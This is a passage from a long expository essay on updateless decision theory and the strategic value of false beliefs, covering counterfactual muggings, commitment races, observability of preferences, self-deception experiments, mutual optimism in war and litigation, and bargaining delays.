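Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives a different reason to worry about the prior. In a repeated version of the mugging, the being comes back every week and always refers to the same coin toss. Each week it asks for $100, and would have paid $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The calculation never changes, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 to benefit a world it has long known isn't real.

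Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would start to doubt the policy at some point. He also thinks the example exposes a hidden assumption. Decision theorists usually give the agent exactly the probabilities in the story, but a real agent would have to learn what situation it was in. To do that, it needs a broad prior, which gives some weight to a great many possible worlds, including some strange ones.

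In one of them, which Demski calls Lizard World, powerful lizards reward agents whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. An updateless agent that gave Lizard World a probability of one half might refuse the mugging on Earth to earn the lizards' reward, and it would keep refusing no matter how much evidence it had that it lived on Earth. An early reply to Nesov made a similar point with a second being that rewards people who would refuse the first. If that reward is also $1,000, Ruth should be willing to pay only when the chance of meeting the second being instead of the first is below 31%.

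Demski imagines a defender of pure updatelessness replying that the agent gives up money in one world only when it has a good reason in another. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is not necessarily a good one. The defender says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. Demski points out that people often trust beliefs they don't yet have. Alice can think that Bob's opinion is more accurate than hers, or that her own opinion will be more accurate next year, without knowing what Bob thinks or what she will think by then.

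He then asks which prior the defender would give to a powerful AI system. The defender would like to use humanity's prior, but nobody knows exactly what it is. If there were two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic, even the defender would want the system to find out which was right and change its prior to match. Demski concludes that agents need some mixture of updating and not updating, but he doesn't claim to know what mixture.

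Defenders of updatelessness also argue that any other kind of agent would want to rewrite itself. Before the toss, an ordinary agent that knew about the mugging would choose to turn itself into one that pays. Demski replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own design either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic theorems in *Understanding Trust* about when agents preserve their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

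Demski has not abandoned the theory. In *coherent care*, he argues that it gives the best results in a broad class of problems in which the agent's beliefs match the true odds. But he counts the need for a prior as "a real cost". An ordinary agent can decide from its present beliefs alone, while an updateless one also needs an earlier set of beliefs. Somebody has to specify those earlier beliefs, including which mathematical truths were among them.

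### When thinking is a way of learning

Suppose the being uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks Ruth for $100 if the digit is even and rewards her if it is odd. She has never worked out the digit, so she considers even and odd equally likely. (The being must not have picked a digit it already knew was even. Soto suggests that it could ask Ruth for a random number beforehand and use the digit in that position.) Before doing the calculation, Ruth would want to be someone who pays, just as she would with a coin. But with pi, she can find out which case she is in just by thinking.

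Yudkowsky would answer that she can do the calculation and pay anyway. That works if she has settled her policy first, but settling a policy also takes thought, and she learns mathematical facts by thinking. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why this matters so much. In the simple models, an agent learns only by observation and is as clever at the start as it will ever be, so it can write down what to do after every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the list blindly. An agent that also learns mathematics becomes cleverer over time. Its earliest self can't list findings it can't imagine, so it has to hand control to a later self that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a human trying to direct a more powerful AI system.

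In Chicken, B may discover what A will do by working through A's reasoning before A acts. If B would swerve on discovering that A will dare, A gains by being an agent whose reasoning leads to daring. B therefore has an incentive to fix its policy before thinking much about A, even though it knows least about what it is doing at that point. When both agents have this incentive, the result is a commitment race.

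A participant in the 2024 discussion doubted that either agent could really decide first, since each is a program that only discovers what it was always going to decide. Soto replied that neither agent knows its output in advance. Until it finishes, each can only guess how its choice is connected to the other's, and those guesses affect the rest of its reasoning.

Another participant proposed a compromise, an agent that updates on the results of its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It still pays when the mugger uses a coin. It loses out in the version that uses a digit of pi, but the participant thought such cases would be rare, and that an agent who expected one could find another way to commit itself, perhaps by building a second agent.

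Soto had two objections. The first was that philosophers since W. V. O. Quine have doubted that there is a sharp line between facts known by reasoning and facts known by experience. Soto was willing to set that aside, but he worried more that other agents might not accept the compromise. He would accept it if they all did, but any that refused could take advantage of those that accepted.

Both objections apply in Chicken. Suppose A is a program that always dares. B may dare anyway if it learns this from an observation, such as watching A's car, but swerves if it learns it from a calculation, such as running a copy of A's program. A would therefore do best to publish its code. The proponent accepted that the compromise gives up some potential gains, and preferred that to the confusion of not updating on logic at all. The compromise may be sensible for an agent that seldom meets opponents like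 A, but it doesn't preserve the claim that a well-designed agent never loses by learning.

### An old prior and a false belief

An updateless driver who dares when they see an oncoming car can look just like a driver who is sure the other will swerve. Both act on probabilities that the evidence no longer supports. The table compares the payoff of a deluded B, who believes that A always swerves but still responds to evidence, with that of an updateless B, whose policy is always to dare.

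| | Deluded B | Updateless B |
|---|---|---|
| **A predicts B, and B cannot see A** | 0 | 0 |
| **A predicts B, and B sees A in time to react** | −1 | 0 |
| **A always dares, and B cannot see A** | −10 | −10 |
| **A always dares, and B sees A in time to react** | −1 | −10 |

If the deluded driver can see, it loses its advantage over an opponent who predicts it, but it is saved from an opponent who cannot give way. Showing the updateless driver the truth neither weakens its position nor saves it. Similarly, Schelling's seller who really cannot accept less than $17,000 would eventually convince an overconfident buyer of this, but an updateless buyer would walk away from the house unless its policy already made an exception for such sellers. However, that policy can include exceptions that no contract could, because no third party has to check whether they apply.

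The two drivers differ most clearly in what they know. The deluded driver believes that A will swerve, while the updateless driver knows that A will dare and that both cars will crash. The updateless driver can use that knowledge for anything except the choice its policy has already settled, so it can still brace for the impact.

In the two-firm market, if its rival could predict its output, an updateless firm could produce the same 6 units as the firm that overestimated demand, but refuse the rent that the mistaken firm agreed to pay. It would also produce 6 units after the rival had settled on 3, even though it would know that producing less would raise its profit.

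This comparison favours the updateless agent as long as its prior was reasonable. If the prior was wrong, the agent's policy still rests on a false belief, one it formed earlier. Soto's main worry was about agents that fix their policies after thinking about a problem for only a few seconds. Such an agent might later discover that half of all drivers are stubborn and understand that its policy was a mistake. It might still dare because the policy didn't account for that discovery, whereas the deluded driver would have swerved.

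## Whether a false belief must be visible and genuine

A driver's false confidence can make another driver swerve only if the other driver knows about or suspects that confidence. Economists who argue that selection favours false beliefs have mostly assumed that rivals know about them. One objection is that people can't see each other's beliefs, and if a profitable belief had a visible sign, others could learn to display the sign without holding the belief.

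### What a hidden error costs

In the two-firm market, a firm that openly overestimates the intercept of 12 by 3 earns 18 instead of 16, because its rival cuts output from 4 to 3. If the same error is hidden, the rival keeps producing 4, the mistaken firm produces 5.5, and its profit falls to 13.75, the same loss that the manager's hidden bonus caused.

Now suppose the rival discovers the error with probability p, and the mistaken firm doesn't know whether it has. If the mistaken firm produces x, a rival that has discovered the error produces (12 − x)/2, and one that hasn't produces 4. The mistaken firm's expected true profit is then

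x(8 − 2p) − x²(1 − p/2)

Profit is highest when output is x = (8 − 2p)/(2 − p), where it equals (4 − p)²/(1 − p/2). A firm chooses this output when its error is p(4 − p)/(2 − p).

| Chance that the rival discovers the error | Most profitable error | Output with that error | Expected profit with that error | Expected profit with an error of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 13.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.11 | 16.01 | 14.06 |
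| 0.5 | 1.17 | 4.67 | 16.33 | 15.51 |
| 0.9 | 2.54 | 5.64 | 17.47 | 17.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |

Some error is profitable whenever p, the chance that the rival discovers it, is above zero, but when p is small the gain is only roughly p². If the rival notices one time in ten, the best possible error adds only 0.01 to a profit of 16. An error of 3 loses money unless the rival discovers it more than about 61% of the time.

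### Full, partial and no observability

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, used the indirect evolutionary approach to study the same question for a wide range of games, with players who may have any preferences. Their results are relevant to false beliefs about payoffs, since a player with such a belief also maximises something other than its true payoff. In their model, each player sees the opponent's preferences with some probability, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is among the players.

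If players never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with true payoffs. Otherwise a newcomer who cared only about true payoffs could earn more than the others, and opponents could not treat the newcomer differently. *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 2001) examined the link between evolving preferences and Nash equilibrium. In the same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied hidden preferences. They found that caring only about true payoffs is stable in a vast range of settings if people interact in groups that are small compared with the population, as summarised by Tu and Juang (2018) in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*. Selection doesn't remove every hidden distortion, however. A firm whose two errors cancel out still produces 4 and earns as much as an accurate firm.

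If players always see each other's preferences, Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning roughly that players could not all do better by acting differently. In the earlier result, two firms settle on errors of 2.4 and earn 11.52 each, although they could earn 18 each by producing 3. The results differ because Dekel and colleagues allow more kinds of newcomer. Suppose some firms produce 4.8 against a mistaken firm, as another mistaken firm would, but produce 3 when they recognise one of their own kind. They earn as much as the mistaken firms do against a mistaken firm, and more among themselves, so they spread. Economists call this a "secret handshake". No fixed error about the intercept could make a firm behave in both ways, so the errors of 2.4 are stable only if more flexible newcomers are ruled out.

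Partial observability has a surprising effect. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. Now let in a few newcomers who cooperate only when they see that their partner is another newcomer, which each does with probability p. They still get 1 against the defectors. Against each other, they get

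3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p

on average, so they do better than the defectors however small p is. Tu and Juang give another prisoner's dilemma in which any chance of observation makes mutual defection unstable. The payoffs matter, though. In the disk-space game described earlier, where a lone cooperator's loss is large compared with the gains from cooperation, newcomers of this kind would have to recognise each other more than half the time.

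These newcomers also depend on never mistaking a defector for one of their own. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal about an opponent's preferences is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria, in which each player has a single best response, are stable however often the signal arrives. A rare but perfectly clear signal can therefore matter more than a frequent but very noisy one.

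*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) lists some other conditions in which dispositions that depart from true payoffs can survive even when other players can't see them. For example, altruism can spread if altruists tend to meet other altruists. But this works because of who meets whom, not because other players give way to someone who seems determined.

### Faking the sign

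Suppose that firms that overestimate the intercept by 3 show a visible sign of it, such as a boastful manner. Some other firms feign the belief by copying the manner, but they know that the intercept is 12 and act on that knowledge. A rival that trusts the sign produces 3. A firm that really holds the belief then produces 6 and earns 18, while a faker produces 4.5, its best response to 3, and earns 20.25.

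As fakers become more common, the rival reacts less to the sign. If the rival knows that a fraction f of the boastful firms are fakers, it produces 3 + f.

| Share of boastful firms that are fakers | Rival's output | Profit of a firm that holds the belief | Profit of a faker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 | 20.25 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 16.89 | 19.14 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 15.81 | 18.06 |
| Almost 1 | 4 | 13.75 | 16 |

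The faker always earns 2.25 more than the believer, so fakers displace believers, and boasting stops indicating what a firm believes. Once about 46% of the boastful firms are fakers, a firm that holds the false belief would do better to be openly accurate. The false belief can last only if faking it costs more than 2.25.

The economist Larry Samuelson raised this objection to the indirect evolutionary approach in 2001. It applies equally to Frank's argument about emotions, because a blush is a sign of trustworthiness only if dishonest people cannot control their blushing. Samuelson and Arthur Robson later wrote that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", since animals and people so often mislead each other. They wanted models in which preferences, the signs of preferences and reactions to those signs evolve together.

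In Heller and Mohlin's model, each player has preferences and a level of cunning, and more cunning means a larger deduction from the player's payoff. When two players meet, the more cunning one deceives the other with a probability that depends on both levels. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best response to that belief. If neither player is deceived, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

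In the cooperation game above, for example, suppose everyone has the lowest level of cunning and prefers to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate, but to defect against anyone else. A would-be cheat with no cunning gains nothing, because others recognize it and defect. A cunning cheat gets 4 instead of 3 whenever it deceives its partner. If deception succeeds with probability q and the necessary cunning reduces the cheat's payoff by k, cheating is better on average only if q is greater than k. For cooperation to survive, a level of cunning that works half the time must therefore reduce the payoff by at least 0.5.

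Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the lowest available value of k/q. They prove that in almost all games, a stable population must play efficiently and have the lowest level of cunning. If players can also punish a cheat, the efficient outcome is stable only if one player's gain from cheating on it is no greater than the effective cost of deception. If the gain is greater, the population has no stable state. Games of pure conflict such as rock-paper-scissors are an exception. In these games they find a stable mixture in which more cunning players win more often, but their cunning lowers their payoff by as much as the extra wins raise it.

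This is encouraging for the idea that visible dispositions can survive fakery, but it relies on the strong assumption that two equally cunning players always see each other's true preferences, even if both are expert deceivers. Heller and Mohlin acknowledge how much depends on this. They also treat skill at deceiving and skill at detecting deception as a single trait, whereas a good liar may be a poor judge of other people. Players in their model benefit from having the right preferences or from planting false beliefs in others, but never from being deceived.

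### When it pays to look weak

A confident bargainer normally wants the other side to see its confidence, but being underestimated has advantages if the talks may end in a fight. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2009) opens with China's entry into the Korean War. In late 1950, China wanted to stop American forces from taking North Korea. An open mobilisation might have deterred them, but China secretly moved over 300,000 troops there instead. American commanders believed they faced no more than about 70,000, launched an offensive to end the war, and met a devastating counter-attack. Revealing its army would have exposed China to the risk of air attacks and a larger American effort.

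In Slantchev's model, one state demands a share of a prize. The other can accept, fight with the forces it has, or pay for more forces and then fight. Buying more forces is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. The table applies his formulas to an example in which strong and weak opponents are equally likely, war costs each side 0.05 of the prize, and extra forces cost 0.1.

| | Chance of winning if the other side does not arm | Chance of winning if it arms |
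|---|---|---|
| **Strong state** | 80% | 60% |
| **Weak state** | 20% | 15% |

In one equilibrium of this example, a weak state always demands 0.45 of the prize. A strong state demands 0.75 half the time and copies the weak state's demand the other half. The larger demand reveals its strength, so the other side arms and fights three times in four. After the smaller demand, the other side doesn't arm, and it fights only half the time. Both demands are worth 0.6 on average to the strong state, but after making the smaller one it hopes for a refusal, because a surprise war is worth 0.75 to it and a settlement only 0.45.

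This limits the value of visible confidence, because an overconfident state that can't help making large demands gives up the chance of surprise. Slantchev's model also implies that a lack of threats or preparations doesn't prove weakness, which makes it harder to infer a state's beliefs from its behavior. His explanation of China's motives is one of several, and historians still argue about whether China wanted to deter the Americans or to fight them.

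### Do people deceive themselves to persuade others?

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, an idea he developed with the psychologist William von Hippel in a 2011 paper. Liars may give themselves away by fidgeting or hesitating, but people who believe what they say have nothing to hide. If Trivers and von Hippel are right, some false beliefs have a visible sign that is hard to fake.

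Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested the hypothesis in Munich. In the main experiment, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in face-to-face interviews that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a prize.

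The right answer is 50% on average. People who did not expect to persuade anyone said 57.8%, and those who did said 62.0%. That difference is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if one unusually pessimistic participant is left out. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 54.4% against 60.8%. Across both experiments, expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by about 6 percentage points, or 0.3 standard deviations.

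The second part of the experiment tested whether confidence helped. Each candidate drew a ball whose colour correctly indicated their performance three times in four, so some candidates became more or less confident by luck. Each candidate then met four employers and told each one, in a single sentence, how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. The employers, who earned more by judging accurately, rated the candidates' chances.

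Each extra percentage point of a candidate's private confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points when Schwardmann and van der Weele compared candidates who had stated the same number. So employers seem to have noticed something besides the words, as Trivers's hypothesis predicts. In other sessions, employers first took a three-minute course in spotting lies, and they didn't seem to respond to private confidence at all. But few candidates in those sessions received misleading news, so the result is hard to interpret.

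Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), in *Strategically delusional*, found a similar pattern online. People overestimated their test performance more when they expected to persuade others of it. When they could seek information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The confidence this gave them made them more persuasive. The increase was small, about 0.65 of a question on a scale of 31. They made their case in writing, so their readers could not have picked up nervous gestures, and someone only pretending to be confident might have written the same text.

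These experiments support the claim that real confidence persuades, but they test a different mechanism from the one in the two-firm market. In that market, the rival knows that the intercept is 12 and cuts output because it knows the other firm is wrong. By contrast, an employer who gives an overconfident candidate a high rating has been misled, and would presumably lower the rating if they knew about the overconfidence. Bargainers could benefit from a false belief that the other side recognizes or from one that misleads the other side, but the experiments test only the second. People can also seem overconfident without deceiving themselves. In experiments, advisers have overstated their confidence to promote themselves, and kept doing so even after clients punished them for it.

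### Debaters who come to believe their side

In a field study, *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed 473 debaters at four international debating competitions. Organisers assign teams to a side at random and give them 15 minutes to prepare, so any later difference between the two sides' beliefs comes from the assignment.

Just before speaking, debaters on opposite sides differed by 7.2 percentage points in how likely they thought relevant factual claims were to be true, with each side favouring the facts that helped it. They also differed by 5.9 points on which side would win the same debate in other rooms. Schwardmann and colleagues asked about other rooms so that debaters' confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer. Before the debates, the two sides showed no clear difference in how they divided money between charities. Raising the prize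 for accurate answers from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts but just as much on who would win.

The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may favour striking results and that laboratory researchers may choose topics on which people are easily swayed. Some earlier effects were also smaller or absent in later experiments. In a well-known 1995 experiment, negotiators in a mock lawsuit formed more self-serving views of the evidence if they knew their side before reading it. A 2019 replication found an effect about half as large. A later experiment did not reproduce a related finding, that people who can take more of a partner's money are more willing to believe that others behave unfairly.

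The debate results have held up better, at least when others reanalysed the same data. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reached the same main conclusions with several other statistical methods. For example, allowing for beliefs at the start of the tournament reduced the difference on factual claims only from 7.2 to 6.2 points. They found a shift only among debaters who argued for a motion, but the surveys before and after the assignment used different factual questions, which makes this result less reliable. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the debaters with the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, and found that both sides had shifted about equally.

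It is less certain whether the debaters gained from the shift. Those whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher, as one would expect if sincerity helps. Brunetti and colleagues could not recompute the results that use individual scores, because publishing the scores would have identified the debaters, but they saw no problem in the code. Believing their own side also cost debaters in the €50 condition about €2 in expected prize money compared with the adjudicators.

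Hearing the other side did little to correct the debaters' beliefs. After an hour of debate, they could list more arguments in their opponents' favour than before, but the two sides still differed by 5.1 points on the facts and 7.9 points on who would win. Most of the difference on the facts remained the next day.

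## What happens when both sides are overconfident

Bargainers have to agree with each other, so if both are overconfident, there may be no agreement that both would accept. Debaters can overrate their own side without this problem because adjudicators decide who wins.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. They can divide it peacefully or fight for it. If they fight, each loses 10 regardless of the outcome, and the winner takes the full 100. Each really has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each. For both of them, any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is therefore at least as good as fighting.

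If A wrongly puts its chance of winning at 0.7, it thinks a fight is worth 60 and accepts nothing less. B still thinks the chances are even and would settle for 40, so A can get 60. But if B is also overconfident and puts its own chance at 0.6, it demands at least 50. The two minimum demands then add up to 110, which is more than the 100 available, so the two sides fight and each gets 40 on average.

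| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of its chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | What A can get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | No deal |

The estimates in the last row add up to 1.3, although the true chances can only add up to 1. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. It prevents a deal only when the excess over 1 is larger than the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize, which here is 20/100, or 0.2. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives the same rule for lawsuits. Lower fighting costs leave less room for error. If fighting cost each side only 2, there would be no deal once the estimates added up to more than 1.04.

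The rule a judge uses to decide a case can magnify the effect of optimism. Suppose a plaintiff claims 100 and a trial costs each side 10. The plaintiff expects the judge to be 60% convinced of the claim, while the defendant expects 40%. If the judge awards money in proportion to how convinced he is, the plaintiff expects to gain 60 − 10 = 50 and the defendant expects to lose 40 + 10 = 50, so they can settle for 50. If the judge instead awards everything to whichever side seems more likely to be right, each side expects to win. The plaintiff then wants at least 90 and the defendant will pay at most 10, so they cannot settle. Yildiz credits James Andreoni and Ray Madoff with showing, in theory and in an experiment, that winner-take-all rules make settlement less likely.

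### Would rational opponents stay optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked how sensible leaders could disagree so badly. Nationalism or some other emotion might distort their judgement. War is also complicated, so analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions. Or each government might know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own troops.

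According to Fearon, fully rational people can disagree only if they have private information, because people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But he thought private information alone was not enough to explain a war. Each government would realise that its estimate left out what the other knew privately. If they shared their information, they would agree on the odds and could find a deal that both preferred to fighting.

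Two governments may not pool their private information because each has reasons to mislead the other. A government can exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide its strength to keep a military advantage. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. These estimates add up to nearly 1.5, though the two sides' chances of winning can't total more than 1. Japan could hardly correct the Russian view by revealing its plans, because that would have made them less useful in the war, which Japan went on to win.

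Honest warnings may also fail. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice because they expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight.

Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational opponents would not need to share their secrets, because each could learn from the other's willingness to fight. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They can then agree to a contest in which the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each pays a small fee to take part. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

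If Alice rolls a 4, she might reason that it beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two, so she should play. But Bob would reason the same way, and would play only with a 4 or higher. Against those numbers, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 isn't worth playing either. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees. So neither should agree to play, whatever they roll.

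Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result for war. If both sides start from the same assumptions and either can choose a settlement instead of fighting, mutual optimism never leads them to fight, because each side takes the other's readiness to fight as a sign that its own chances are worse. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome information.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that a country in a crisis can't simply decline to fight. They use a standard bargaining model, in which two countries also divide 100. Suppose B has 10 and threatens war to get more. B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and only B knows which. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. War costs each side 10, so a strong B accepts 60 or more, while a weak B accepts 20 or more.

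A can avoid war by offering B 60 and keeping 40. If A offers 20 instead, it keeps 80 when B is weak, but a strong B fights, and A then gets only 20 on average. The lower offer is worth the risk unless A thinks the chance of a strong B is above two-thirds. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it thinks that chance is low enough to make the lower offer, and B optimistic when B is strong. By these definitions, war breaks out exactly when both are optimistic.

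Fey and Ramsay had already criticised this kind of model. They argue that once B refuses 20, A knows that B is strong and would rather concede 60 than fight. War follows only because A cannot make another offer in the model. If the two governments had a "hot line", one of them would use it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A could make further offers, it would have no reason to concede anything. It could keep reopening the talks and leave B with 10, although even a weak B would get 20 by fighting. They also argue that one refusal may not end A's optimism. If B could also be moderately strong, A might make a slightly better offer and still end up at war.

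They also doubt that willingness to fight is as informative as willingness to bet. Alice has no reason to bet with a low roll, so if she agrees to bet, she must have rolled high. A weak country may threaten war in the hope of winning concessions, so its threats reveal much less about its strength.

In a later reply, *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) argue that Slantchev and Tarar's result is true by definition, because the two define optimism as whatever leads A to make the risky offer. Fey and Ramsay also point out that once A is optimistic enough to take the risk, more optimism makes war less likely in this model. The table shows this for the example, assuming that A's estimate is correct.

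| Chance that B is strong | A's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 20 | 40% |
| 60% | 20 | 60% |
| 70% | 60 | 0% |

This objection holds for well-founded optimism but not for overconfidence. If the chance of a strong B is really 70% and A thinks it is 40%, A offers 20, and the chance of war rises from 0 to 70%. A's expected payoff falls from 40 to 38. A weak B loses more, getting 20 instead of 60.

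When either country can start a war, one optimistic country is enough to create a risk of war. Fey and Ramsay (2011) illustrate this in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* with an analogy about graduate students who share offices. The light may be on in an office with two students, but lights are also on in offices with one, so it doesn't take two people to turn on a light. Fey and Ramsay's 2016 paper finds that wars can start even between two pessimists, because a weak country may make a risky demand to prove that it is slightly less weak than it might have been.

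Most of this debate concerns leaders who have private information but are otherwise rational. A leader with a distorted belief may not learn from an opponent's willingness to fight, because a leader who is convinced that the enemy is deluded already expects the enemy to be willing. Fey and Ramsay accept that their no-war theorem can fail if the two sides start from different assumptions that no private information explains. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend a model of war in which the two sides start from such assumptions. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect peace when leaders hold the kind of false belief that is supposed to help a bargainer.

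### Why two optimists may still agree at once

Overconfident people who expect too much from waiting often still agree without delay, if they are optimistic about the bargaining itself and not about a judge or a battle. The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed this in 2003 in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*.

In his model, two people divide a dollar that loses value while they argue. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, proposes a split, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose the dollar is worth 100 cents in the first round, 60 in the second and nothing after that. Whoever proposes in the second round can take all 60 cents, because a refusal would leave both with nothing. If each is certain of being that proposer, each expects 60 cents from waiting. No split of 100 cents gives both of them 60, so they wait and lose 40 cents between them.

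Suppose there are four rounds, in which the dollar is worth 100, 60, 36 and 21.6 cents, and each person is always certain that they will make every remaining proposal. We can find the result by working backwards from the last round.

- In the third round, each expects 21.6 cents from waiting. Together they want 43.2 cents, but there are only 36, so they disagree.
- In the second round, they know that refusing means waiting until the fourth. The responder therefore accepts 21.6 of the 60 cents, and the proposer keeps 38.4.
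- In the first round, each expects to be that proposer and get 38.4 cents. Together they want 76.8 cents, so they can divide the 100 cents immediately.

Both are just as overconfident as before. But each knows the other will still be overconfident in the second round, and so will accept only a large share. This makes being the proposer less valuable, so being wrong about who will propose matters less. Yildiz proves that two people who will stay optimistic for long enough always agree immediately. *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (Ortner, 2012) finds that optimism can cause wasteful delays when the amount at stake varies unpredictably, but that the waste disappears if the players can make offers quickly enough.

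Deadlines can cause delay, as the two-round example shows. Optimists may wait until just before the deadline to agree and lose about half of what they were dividing. People also delay when they expect the other side to learn. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, points out that people who think they are right also expect the evidence to prove them right, so each side waits for the evidence to persuade the other.

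For example, suppose each player initially expects to make 80% of the proposals and gives that opinion as much weight as ten past observations. If each round of waiting shrinks the prize by 1%, Yildiz's formulas imply that the players refuse to settle at first, but settle after 13 rounds at the latest. They still disagree at that point, since their estimates of how often they will each propose add up to at least 1.26 instead of 1. They settle because each has given up hope of changing the other's mind soon. Their optimism would take almost 600 rounds to become too small to cause a delay in any version of the model.

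Li and Wong (2011), in *Optimism and Bargaining Inefficiency*, reach a related conclusion about players who each expect to benefit from a third party's arrival. If their optimism is strong but will not last, they wait to agree until the uncertainty is over. Stubborn optimists may therefore waste less time than optimists who are open to evidence. This complicates the usual advice to let the facts settle a disagreement, since the prospect of new facts can delay agreement.

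In Yildiz's model, each player knows exactly how optimistic the other is. He notes that a player's payoff rises with their own optimism, so if beliefs were hidden, players would try to build a reputation for optimism, which he expects would bring back delays.

### Evidence from mock trials, courts and war games

The best-known experiments on this subject use a real injury case from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In a study published in 1993 by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues, 80 pairs of students read the same 27 pages of evidence and played the plaintiff and the defendant. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge who had read the same evidence would award, and received a small payment if the prediction was accurate. The plaintiffs' predictions were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants', and pairs with larger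 gaps were less likely to settle.

That link might have had other causes. For example, quarrelsome people might both exaggerate their case and refuse to settle. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same researchers therefore varied when the students learned their roles. In a further experiment in 1997, some students were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case after they had learned their roles.

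| Condition | Pairs | Gap between predicted awards | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned role before reading the file | 47 | $18,555 | 72% |
| Learned role after reading the file | 47 | $6,936 | 94% |
| No list of weaknesses | 26 | $21,783 | 65% |
| Listed weaknesses in own case | 23 | $4,674 | 96% |

Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, this is good evidence that interpreting the file from one side's point of view can prevent a settlement. It is weaker evidence that the students' predictions were what prevented it. Knowing their role also changed what students considered fair, and people may reject an offer because it insults them even if they expect to do no better in court. The effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest, since the 2019 replication found a bias about half as large. Both members of each pair received the same treatment, so the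 comparison can't show whether one biased negotiator would have gained against an unbiased one.

Field data show similar patterns in people with more at stake. In 1996, Babcock, Xianghong Wang and Loewenstein published a survey of union leaders and school board presidents in Pennsylvania, where teachers' pay talks often refer to comparable districts. The districts the unions considered comparable paid $27,633 on average, and those the boards chose paid $26,922. The gap is small, but strikes were about 49% more likely when the union's list paid $1,000 more than the board's, compared with when the lists matched. A history of bad relations could explain both the differing lists and the strikes. Some respondents may also have given their bargaining position rather than their actual belief.

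Professional experience does not seem to remove the bias. In *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz describe optimism as common even among highly experienced litigators. In a 2010 study, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name a minimum goal for a case they expected to go to trial. The result fell short of that goal in 44% of cases, matched it in 32% and exceeded it in 24%. More experienced lawyers were no better at judging their chances. These cases may exaggerate how overconfident lawyers are in general, because disputes in which both sides are realistic tend to settle early. The study also followed only one side of each case, so it didn't measure how often the two sides' estimates were incompatible.

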